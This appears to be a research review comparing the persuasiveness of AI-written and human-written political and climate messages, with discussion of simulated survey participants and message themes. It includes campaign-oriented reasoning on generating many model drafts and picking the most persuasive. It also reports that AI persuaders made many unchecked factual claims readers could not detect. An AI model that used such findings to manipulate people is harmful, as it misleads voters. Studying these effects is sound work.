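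Newer models may also write more persuasive text. Bai and colleagues gave their smoking prompt to GPT-4 in 2023, found that its messages used similar language to GPT-3's, and expected similar effects. A later experiment suggests that the effects have grown. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with conversations with the same models, on a range of political issues in Britain. The conversations were more persuasive by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone had an effect of about 7 points. Better writing is only one possible reason for the higher figure, because the country, issues and survey questions all differed from those of Bai and colleagues.

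The effect of ordinary climate journalism is a useful comparison for the effect of AI-written messages. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics’ engagement with climate science*, had 2,000 Americans read one climate article each. Average agreement that climate change is happening, has human causes and is a threat rose by 0.8 to 2.7 points. The study compared answers before and after reading, without a control group that skipped the article. The researchers also reminded people of their first answers before letting them revise them, so some of the shift may be due to politeness.

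The AI in that experiment rewrote only the headlines, to make them less off-putting to climate sceptics. This raised the share of climate headlines that sceptics upvoted in a mock social media feed by 11 percentage points, but it did not change how far the articles shifted beliefs. Outside an experiment, getting sceptics to open an article may matter more than making it slightly more persuasive.

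All the AI-written texts in these climate experiments favoured climate policy or reported climate science, and none argued for oil, gas or coal. A message supporting fracking may well be about as persuasive as one supporting a carbon tax, particularly among Republicans, but this is an inference from other issues and from the party gap on guns and smoking.

### Why simulated readers can't replace people

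Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so some researchers use language models as participants instead. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested how well this works. It compared real American adults with "simulated" participants, which were models given the real participants' traits, and "synthetic" participants, which were models given invented profiles. All three groups answered questions before and after either reading a fixed text or chatting with an AI about climate change and single-use plastic.

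The paper's sample sizes are slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives a total of 3,200, but three groups of 1,200 make 3,600. After exclusions there were 1,129 real people, 1,129 simulated participants and 1,200 synthetic ones, or 3,458 in all. The degrees of freedom in the main regressions imply 3,398, which is 60 fewer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. These discrepancies are too small to explain the results.

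The table gives average changes between the first and second answers, as a percentage of each scale.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act sustainably | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The last row is the most revealing because past use of plastic can't change during a survey. Real people's answers stayed almost the same, but the models' answers shifted by about a fifth of the scale, in the direction that makes a person look greener.

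The fixed text served as the control, so the experiment could only test whether chatting worked better than reading. Chatting mostly did not work better for real people.

Simulations also failed as a way to choose messages. Doudkin and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated interactions to pick the four most promising of seven persuasion strategies, but those four hardly differed from one another among real people. On support for climate policies, strategies with higher final scores among synthetic participants tended to have lower scores among people (a correlation of −0.91), although four strategies are too few to establish a pattern.

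A likely reason is that a model told to play a sceptical pensioner writes what such a person might say after hearing a good argument, which could plausibly include changing their mind. Real people have habits, loyalties and bills, and often carry on as before after reading a good argument.

Models also have trouble reproducing people's initial opinions. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, compared model-generated opinions with real survey answers and found systematic errors. Giving the model a more detailed profile helps only partly. Simulated participants, which had more detailed profiles, were closer to real people than synthetic ones were, but their support for climate policies still rose more than three times as much as real people's. The problem extends beyond climate. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human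 belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models had difficulty reproducing how the opinions of 391 people changed when they read Reddit comments on three topics, one of them weight-loss drugs.

### What a shift of two to four points is worth

Suppose support for a carbon tax averages 50 out of 100 and anyone above 50 would vote for it. The number of votes gained from a small shift in opinion depends on how many people are near 50. The table compares two invented populations, both with a standard deviation of about 30 points. In one, opinions form a single bell curve around 50. In the other, half the people cluster around 25 and half around 75, as they might on an issue that divides the parties.

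| Shift in everyone's score | Share in favour, single bell curve | Share in favour, two camps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| 3 points | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| 4 points | 55.3% | 52.7% |

In the divided population, the same shift adds only about half as many new supporters. The gain could be even smaller if the message mainly moves people who already agree, as the results on party and prior support suggest it might. For example, a Democrat whose support rises from 75 to 80 raises the average but was already a supporter.

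These figures also assume that everyone reads the message. Suppose 100,000 of the million voters in a referendum read a campaign's text, and the share in favour among those readers rises by 2 percentage points. The campaign gains 2,000 votes. Because those voters switch sides, the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which would change the result only if the referendum was very close. A language model lowers the cost of writing the text, but not the cost of getting people to read it. Nearly a third of the parents in the experiment with letters from 2050 did not open both texts, even though they were paid to take part.

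Most climate policy never goes to a referendum. Voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, and someone whose support for a carbon tax has grown slightly may still vote for the party that opposes it. Bai and colleagues measured support right after people had read one side of the argument, but opponents can send messages too, and a voter may hear from them several times before election day. They also point out that real campaigns usually have little or no effect on voters.

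## Are AI-written messages more persuasive than those written by people?

At the same length, a message written by a language model is usually at least as persuasive as one by an ordinary person, and about as persuasive as one by a professional. When the model's message is more persuasive, the difference is mostly one to three points out of 100. In live conversation, however, AI systems beat champion debaters by four to six points in experiments published in 2026, largely because they could write far more text than a person can type. Only one of these comparisons is about climate alone, and none reports a separate result for arguments in favour of oil, gas or coal.

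### Published climate journalism

*Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles* reports the experiment that most closely matches this subject. In this preregistered experiment, 1,746 people in the United States read climate articles written by people or by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The GPT-4 versions kept the titles and content of the human ones. *Inspiring climate action*, a conference abstract by Thurgood, Balietti and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. The originals were stories from the podcast Climate Connections, and GPT-4 wrote its versions to the same length.

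The project tested whether a story encourages people to take climate action themselves, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's outline. Getting people to take such action is probably harder than shifting their support for a policy. In an experiment on 13,000 Americans, human-written climate messages changed beliefs but not donations, according to ScienceUpFirst's *a registered report megastudy*.

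GPT-4's articles were at least as persuasive as the human-written originals, but not necessarily more so. The articles used four emotional approaches (hope, threat, sadness and anger), and there was no evidence that the choice mattered, for GPT-4 or for the human writers. Articles that readers rated as more convincing and more novel were also more persuasive. The link with convincingness is hard to interpret, because readers who have just been persuaded by an article will naturally call it convincing. The link with novelty is more informative, because it suggests that readers respond to facts or stories that are new to them.

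A journalist had already found each story that GPT-4 wrote up and decided what belonged in it, so the experiment compared two ways of writing the same material. It did not test whether GPT-4 could have come up with that material. The originals also came from a podcast, and text written to be heard may work less well when read.

### Ordinary people

Most studies compare AI-written messages with ones written by laypeople, because laypeople are easy to recruit online. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-3's messages on smoking and guns were about as persuasive as those by lay writers. More recent models have been slightly more persuasive than lay writers.

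The largest recent test of short texts is the last of five studies in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). British adults wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words giving their opinion on a political proposition, and listed their reasons as bullet points. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then turned the bullet points into a paragraph of 100 to 150 words, which the writer could edit. In the main study, writers edited fewer than a quarter of the AI paragraphs, usually only lightly. In June 2026, 7,996 other people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading one of these paragraphs. The 100 propositions covered mainstream UK politics, including climate policy.

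AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers an average of 1.41 points further than the same writers' own paragraphs. This average covers two groups of paragraph pairs that Röttger and colleagues picked: 200 in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer the most, and 200 in which it had changed them the least. The AI version was ahead by 2.87 points in the high-change pairs, but there was no detectable difference in the low-change pairs (p = 0.88).

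AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. For example, on a scale of 0 to 100, writers who seemed unconfident in their own words seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those who already seemed confident gained only 2.6. The high-change pairs therefore probably contain many poor human paragraphs, and much of the 2.87 points may come from improving them. The design also favored AI because the researchers left out pairs in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, and because they had asked people to explain an opinion rather than to change anyone's mind.

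*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared social media posts written by GPT-4.5 with posts written by people, all asking for donations to cancer charities. All posts were limited to 280 characters. In the first experiment, with 658 American readers, the human writers were 16 graduate students and postgraduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, with 642 readers, they were 164 laypeople competing for ten $10 prizes, awarded for the most effective posts. Readers could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among six charities, one for each post they saw.

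In the first experiment, the average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for posts by the trained writers. In the second, it received 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for the laypeople's posts. These differences, about 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post, are statistically significant but small. Readers were also dividing a fixed sum, so giving more to one charity left less for the others. The experiments therefore show that AI posts do slightly better in competition with human ones, but not that a charity switching to AI would raise more money overall.

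Still, the character limit makes this a useful test, because GPT-4.5 had a small lead even though it could not write several times as much as the people did.

### Political consultants

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had eight consultants from US political firms write 18 messages of under 200 words. GPT-4 wrote messages of around 187 words, the average length of the consultants' texts. The messages argued both sides of three topics, none of them about energy: vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and the deportation of illegal immigrants.

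The 4,955 participants, about half Republicans and half Democrats, read either one message on each topic or no message. The table shows how much more GPT-4's messages shifted readers' views than the consultants' did when the model was not told to write as a partisan.

| Position argued | GPT-4's lead in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| For vaccine mandates | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.86 | 0.41 |
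| Against deportations | −0.07 | 0.95 |
| Against vaccine mandates | 6.27 | below 0.001 |
| Elections are rigged | 4.14 | 0.002 |
| For deportations | 3.39 | 0.02 |

GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the consultants' on the three positions associated with the American left, and more persuasive on the three associated with the right. All the consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they don't seem to have put less effort into them, but people may be worse at arguing for positions they reject. The tie on the left-leaning positions, in the top half of the table, is therefore the better comparison.

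Research on energy could easily run into the same problem. If GPT-4 wrote a more persuasive case for more drilling than Democratic consultants did, that would be little evidence of how the model compares with an oil company's own copywriters, who make this case for a living and may well believe it.

Another weakness is the small number of texts. Each position had only three messages by consultants, so one weak message could noticeably lower the human score. The statistical models allow for differences between readers, but having nearly 5,000 of them doesn't make up for having so few writers.

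### Telling the model to speak as a partisan

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues also told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican. They expected readers to be more open to someone who sounded like a member of their own party. Compared with GPT-4's ordinary messages, those written as if by a member of the reader's party were 1.23 points more persuasive when arguing for a position and 1.28 points less persuasive when arguing against one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

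One likely reason is that the impersonation was poor. Readers correctly identified the supposed author's partisanship only 46% of the time. The prompt had also banned obvious cues, such as naming a party, so readers had to infer the author's side from the arguments alone. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may have misrepresented what each party's supporters think, and that training models on people's ratings of their answers can push them towards the most common view in a group. A Republican reader may then get a message that sounds like a stereotypical Republican, which could be off-putting.

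Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were never reliably more persuasive than messages written with no assigned role. They did work better than messages in the other party's voice on some topics, by 4.26 points for claims that elections are rigged and 3.69 points for arguments against vaccine mandates. Most of that gap could therefore come from the other party's voice making messages less persuasive.

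### Seven studies pooled

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) produced one combined estimate from seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The studies came from 112 separate records found in a search for experiments published up to May 2025. Together they provided 12 estimates and had 17,422 participants.

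| Subject of the study | AI model | Format | Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Following the persuader's advice | 708 |
| Political issues, chatbot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Attitude | 8,411 |
| Debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | Attitude | 600 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Single text | Policy support, intention | 734 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Single text | Agreement | 4,116 |
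| Vaccination messages | GPT-3 | Single text | Perceived persuasiveness | 1,245 |
| Smoking and gun policies (Bai and colleagues) | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Single text | Policy support | 1,608 |

The pooled difference between the AI and human groups was a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. With a standard deviation of 30 points, as in earlier examples, the estimate is 0.6 points and the interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.8.

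The pooled result shows no significant difference between AI-written and human-written messages, but it is too imprecise to show that they are equally persuasive. It rules out a large average gap in either direction, but not a smaller one that a campaign would care about. An advantage of 2.8 points, for example, would be nearly as large as the whole effect of a typical AI-written message in the experiments by Bai and colleagues.

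The 12 estimates behind the average also vary, and chance doesn't explain about 76% of that variation, so the true difference seems to depend on the circumstances. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), whose quiz experiment is in the first row of the table, found a clear AI advantage, while other studies in the set found ties or a human advantage. Noels and colleagues, who reviewed a wider range of work, conclude that AI systems have frequently matched or beaten people, which is compatible with an average difference near zero.

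Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the subject affected how persuasive AI was compared with people, and found no significant effect of any of them individually. An equation combining all three explained 82% of the variation between studies, and in it conversations favoured AI far more than single texts did. But that equation estimates six numbers from 12 data points, so it would fit quite well even if the factors were irrelevant. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 under similar conditions, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn of overfitting, and I² (the share of variation beyond chance) is about the only part of this analysis that seems safe to use.

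The studies also differ in what they measured and what they compared AI messages with. The vaccination study measured only perceived persuasiveness. Nearly half of all participants come from the political chatbot study, which Noels and colleagues describe as a comparison with human video advertisements. The newest model tested is from early 2025, and no study is mainly about climate or energy.

### Debaters and canvassers in conversation

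*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with the strongest human persuaders tested so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people in Britain held 18,978 typed conversations with a human or an AI system, without being told which. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions before and after the conversation. The AI systems used models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

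The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, knew them three weeks in advance, and could win up to £1,000. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

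| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43) | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

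Every lead in the table is statistically significant. No individual did better than AI once the researchers allowed for chance. The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read their old transcripts with scores, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they were 1.0 point more persuasive, but this gain could be due to chance.

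The fourth experiment measured donations. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI had lost most of its advantage over people in changing attitudes. Its lead was 1.5 points, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

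### Speed and quantity

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them 95 seconds to write. The AI wrote 294 words and began almost at once. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to about 92 seconds per message and limited them to about 55 words. Under these limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

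The researchers think factual claims are the reason. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average effect very well (R² = 0.89). Accuracy mattered less, since counting only the accurate claims gave a worse prediction and people largely could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

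But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else they did made up the difference. The restriction also made the AI's messages both shorter and slower. People enjoyed the slower conversations less, so some of the AI's drop in persuasiveness may come from making them wait a minute and a half for two or three sentences.

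A short static text removes most of what gave AI the advantage in these conversations. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and a coached debater about 280, estimated by multiplying average message length by the average number of turns. Losing to the AI in a 15-minute typed conversation doesn't show that a person would also lose if each side wrote a 200-word message and had a week to do it. The restricted AI, which tied with the coached debaters, is the more relevant comparison for short messages.

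However, AI at human pace tied with exceptional people. Its effect works out at about 9.7 points, roughly double the 4.7 points for random laypeople in an earlier experiment of the series. It therefore probably still beats the average person, which fits AI's small leads over lay writers in the tests of short texts. This is only indirect evidence about messages, because it comes from conversations, where a persuader can answer the other person's objections.

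### What makes a comparison fair

Length is the easiest condition to match, and the comparisons with consultants, journalists and charity writers all matched it, but format is harder. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots running on four leading models of 2025 all shifted views on immigration more than a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, but only the chatbots could respond to each person. The result may be a good guide to what a campaign should buy, but it doesn't show that a model makes better arguments than a person.

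An unfamiliar format can also handicap an expert. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that consultants may be more used to writing slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. The canvassers presumably do most of their work by talking. In the 2026 conversations, nobody could paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. This kept people from using AI, but it also kept professionals from using prepared answers they might normally have available.

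How much research time human writers should get in a fair comparison depends on what is being compared. Consultants often work in teams and spend weeks on a campaign's text, so a message that one of them wrote for an experiment may be well below their best. Giving people more time makes the comparison a better test of skill. A campaign manager may care more about cost, where AI has a large advantage. Eight hours of research at the debaters' rate of £30 an hour costs £240 before any writing begins, while a model drafts a message in seconds.

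Paying people for good results seems to matter less than one might expect. The laypeople competing for $10 in the donation experiments did no better against GPT-4.5 than the trained writers had. In the conversations, selected laypeople offered larger prizes outperformed randomly chosen ones by 2.5 points, but they had also come through a tournament and practised for three hours, so the prizes can't explain the whole difference. The results for the Democratic consultants suggest that believing in the position may matter more than being paid. Tests of arguments about energy should therefore use writers who already support the position, as Bai and colleagues did.

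A campaign can have a model write fifty messages and pick the best, so an experiment that uses one at random will understate how persuasive the campaign could be. The possible gain depends on how much the drafts differ. As a rough guide, individual persuaders within each group in the 2026 conversations differed by a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If drafts vary as much as that, always finding the best of five would add about 0.8 points on average, and the best of fifty about 1.6. The gain for five drafts is close to the 0.94 points that Bai and colleagues gained when people chose among five AI-written messages. But nobody can spot the best draft every time, and human writers can also choose among drafts, so a fair test would give both sides the same chance to select.

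Last, most of the single-text comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-4, so they don't show how newer models would perform. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that newer models would win easily. The researchers had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten US issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small lead seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do both, making it bigger adds little to the persuasiveness of a short message.

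Models have changed in more than size since then. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points to a model's effect in conversation, but that the further training developers give a model afterwards can add more. It is much less clear whether this also holds for a 200-word message. GPT-4.5's narrow win in the donation posts suggests that newer models have some advantage over lay writers in very short texts, but the consultants competed only against the late-2023 version of GPT-4.

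## Does it matter whether a message appeals to the economy, health or patriotism?

On average, a message's theme seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In experiments with human-written texts, arguments about jobs, health or energy security usually did no better than arguments about climate change itself, and patriotic appeals worked in some experiments but not others. Appeals to the purity of American land have a somewhat better record. For AI-written messages, most of the evidence on themes comes from readers' opinions of the messages, and no experiment seems to have tested the same themes on both sides of the energy debate.

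### How a theme could work

Suppose that a person's support for a local wind farm is a weighted average of how good the project looks to them on each thing they consider:

support = sum of (weight of each consideration × rating of the wind farm on it)

A hypothetical reader rates a wind farm 30 out of 100 on cost and 80 on health, and gives cost 70% of the weight and health 30%. Their overall support is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45. A health message may make health feel more important to them without giving them any new information. If health's weight rises to 40%, support rises to 50. A patriotic message may instead add a consideration they had never connected with wind farms, such as independence from foreign fuel. If they rate the project 70 on that and give it a fifth of the total weight, with cost and health keeping their original ratio, support also rises to 50.

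A theme can also signal that the author is on the reader's side. A Republican who sees a flag and the word "heritage" may trust the message more without thinking much about the argument.

By the same arithmetic, a theme could backfire. An economic message that raises the weight a reader gives to cost from 70% to 80% lowers their support to 40, unless it also convinces them that wind power is cheaper than they thought.

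These explanations predict different results. If themes work by giving people new things to consider, a familiar argument about green jobs should have little effect on people who have heard it many times. If they work as signals, patriotic language should have the most effect on people whose party usually opposes the policy.

### The ten most-cited climate messages

A megastudy tests many messages at once on the same sample, so differences in timing, participants or survey questions can't explain why one message beats another. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the study's plan in August 2023 based on its design, so disappointing results could not prevent publication.

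Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. According to ScienceUpFirst, the most successful one stressed that scientists agree on human-caused climate change and warned readers about fake debates that make the science look unsettled. A message about protecting the purity of American land also did well. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about scientific agreement had the strongest effect on the belief that the world has warmed over the past century, which is a belief about science rather than support for a policy.

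None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. Their effects varied little between the parties, which counts against the idea that themes work mainly by signalling which side the author is on. But the megastudy could not establish how the messages worked, because the most effective ones changed several of the possible causes at once.

The ranking of the messages is less certain than the finding that some of them worked. If the participants were split evenly between ten messages and a control group, each group had about 1,230 people. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points and the analysis didn't adjust for earlier answers, the margin of error on the difference between two messages would be about 2 points. Two messages with true effects of 2 and 3 points could therefore be ranked in the wrong order.

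Citation counts are also a poor guide to whether a message works. Before the megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues ran five replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, and found only limited evidence that the strategies were persuasive.

### Jobs and health

Bernauer and McGrath, in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risks, on innovation and green jobs, on community life, or on health. The choice of text did not consistently affect support for policy, personal intentions or willingness to act as a citizen. In one experiment, the justifications other than climate risks seemed to lower policy support among people who did not think climate change was serious, but this could be chance.

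Everyone in these experiments read an argument for climate policy, so the result shows only that arguments about jobs and health had no clear advantage over arguments about climate risk. The experiments were too small to detect a difference of a point or two. With about 240 readers per text and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on a comparison would be 4 to 5 points.

Bernauer and McGrath suggest that people have already heard most of these arguments, and the replies to them, before they enter an experiment. They therefore advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification. Climate Home News, in its coverage of their results, noted a 2012 paper which found that focusing on public health made people feel hopeful about climate change. But feeling hopeful doesn't necessarily lead people to support a policy. The letters from 2050 increased empathy but did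 not detectably increase support.

A much larger American experiment also offers little evidence that campaigns about jobs or health work. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 exercises, each about five minutes long, on 31,324 people. Many exercises asked participants to write as well as read or watch something. The control group watched a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign a petition, write to their political representative, donate money or promise to take other actions.

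One exercise promised jobs, economic growth, cleaner air and affordable energy, and had participants write about such benefits in their own lives. It did no better than the knot video on any kind of advocacy. Another presented climate change as a threat to health. It seemed to increase financial advocacy (donating, or promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels), but the effect was no longer significant after correcting for the study's 68 comparisons.

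The exercise on jobs appealed to both the economy and health, so its failure can't be attributed to either theme alone. Goldwert and colleagues measured advocacy rather than attitudes, so the exercise may still have changed some opinions.

Future generations may be a better theme than jobs. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* (Spaiser and Nisbett, 2025) cites a study by Marshall and colleagues of 60,000 people in 23 countries. In that study, an appeal to protect the planet for future generations was 12 times as persuasive as one about green jobs, opportunities and growth. This ratio can be misleading because it doesn't show how large either effect was. It would be 12 if the effects were 6 points and 0.5 points, or 1.2 points and 0.1 points.

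### Opposite reactions that cancel out

An average difference near zero could mean that nobody cares about the theme, or that different people react to it in opposite ways. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, with 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Participants read a short introduction about either the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the floods and droughts that climate change brings. They then rated the same three proposals: more renewable energy, better energy efficiency, and a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport.

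The researchers had expected an appeal to energy security to gain more support than one to climate, as it had in some earlier American experiments. Average support was 4.79 on a seven-point scale after the energy security introduction and 4.76 after the climate one. On a 0–100 scale, support was about 0.4 points higher after the energy security introduction (95% confidence interval roughly −0.4 to 1.3).

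Lindahl and colleagues also asked participants which recent crisis had most changed how they saw their future. Climate change was named by 24%, the economy by 21% and immigration by 20%. Compared with the energy introduction, the climate introduction raised support among people who named climate change and lowered it among those who named immigration or the economy. The average effect is each group's effect weighted by its share of participants. If the climate introduction moved these groups by +3, −2 and −2 points (invented figures) and left everyone else unchanged, the average would be only −0.1 points.

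The people who named a given crisis in one half of the experiment may not be quite comparable with those who named it in the other. Among the 11,348 people in the main analysis, 1,053 of those who read the climate introduction named the energy crisis, compared with 916 of those who read the energy introduction. For the economy, the figures were 1,153 and 1,264. Random assignment should have made them nearly equal, and the probability of a mismatch this large across all five groups is only about 0.001. If participants named their crisis after reading the introduction, the text may have influenced their choice.

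### Patriotism and the purity of American land

In psychology, moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American conservatives tend to give the last three more weight than liberals do, which suggests that an environmental message that appeals to those concerns might persuade conservatives.

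The best-known test is by Wolsko and colleagues, in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016). Conservatives were more favourable to environmental causes when the message was about patriotism, obeying authority and defending the purity of nature, according to Oregon State University's *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016). Later attempts to reproduce the result have had little success. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer's *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (2026) reported two studies, and appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023) tested messages about loyalty, authority and purity separately on 705 American adults, and none narrowed the gap more than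 an ordinary environmental message did.

A 2024 experiment at New York University found that a patriotic message increased belief in climate change among both liberals and conservatives. According to Washington Square News (2024), one group read that protecting the environment was patriotic and would preserve the American "way of life", while the other read a passage unrelated to the environment.

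These results may differ because of the comparison texts. The 2024 study compared its message with an unrelated passage, which the message could outperform simply by being about climate, while the 2023 replication compared its messages with another environmental message.

Goldwert and colleagues also tested a patriotic exercise, which had the largest effect on writing to a political representative, though it was not among the best at increasing advocacy overall. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, equivalent to a rise from the control group's 41% to about 47%. The analysis was exploratory, but the result might still matter to a campaign because the letters were real and the researchers delivered them.

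An appeal to purity did better. An exercise about keeping "America's treasures" pure and sacred increased financial advocacy by 6 percentage points overall and by 7 among Republicans. It also had the largest effect on real donations, raising them by 7% of the maximum participants could give. Voelkel and colleagues found no effect on donations from any message, but they tested short messages, whereas Goldwert and colleagues also asked participants to write about why nature should be kept pure. Writing an argument may persuade people more than reading one.

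Purity and patriotism are hard to separate in these texts, because the land that readers are told to keep pure is always American. Some messages combine even more themes. One text in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment in 63 countries, refers to the reader's nationality, agreement among scientists and military experts, and the purity of air, water and land. It also calls clean energy the national solution to the climate crisis, and participants saw a picture of someone holding their country's flag. Even if a text like this persuades people, nobody can tell which theme was responsible.

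### Moral appeals written by GPT-3

The closest test of themes in AI-written climate messages is a small British pilot, *How convincing are AI-generated moral arguments for climate action?* (Nisbett and Spaiser, 2023). In it, 371 people rated how convincing they found one-sentence arguments, on a scale from 1 to 6. The arguments drew on the five concerns of moral foundations theory and a sixth that the researchers added, "good ancestors", the wish to leave future generations a habitable planet. Half of the participants saw arguments about the harm of doing nothing, and half saw arguments about the benefits of acting.

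| Moral concern | Negative statements, average rating | Best positive statement |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Fairness | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Purity | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Good ancestors | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Authority | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Loyalty | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Appeals to compassion, fairness and being a good ancestor ranked highest among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, although the "right-leaning" group included everyone at the midpoint of the political scale. Loyalty, the concern closest to patriotism, ranked at or near the bottom. Arguments about economic gains also did poorly, since the researchers had grouped them under loyalty and authority.

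These ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, and nobody measured support for a climate policy before or after. Even a firm opponent of carbon taxes could agree with the highest-rated sentence, "The Earth is our only home, and we have a responsibility to protect it". Participants also tended to find a statement less convincing if it was new to them, so they may have rated some sentences highly for repeating what they already thought. In the experiment with GPT-4's climate articles, by contrast, the articles that readers found more novel were also more persuasive.

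People are also bad at judging what will persuade others. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked climate advocates and sceptics to predict how climate articles would affect sceptics. Advocates expected no change, and sceptics expected the articles to backfire. In the actual experiment, with 1,000 American sceptics, those who read a climate article became more concerned than the control group, by over 0.2 standard deviations. Their support for climate policies did not change overall, though it rose among the weaker sceptics, so greater concern did not reliably mean greater support for policy.

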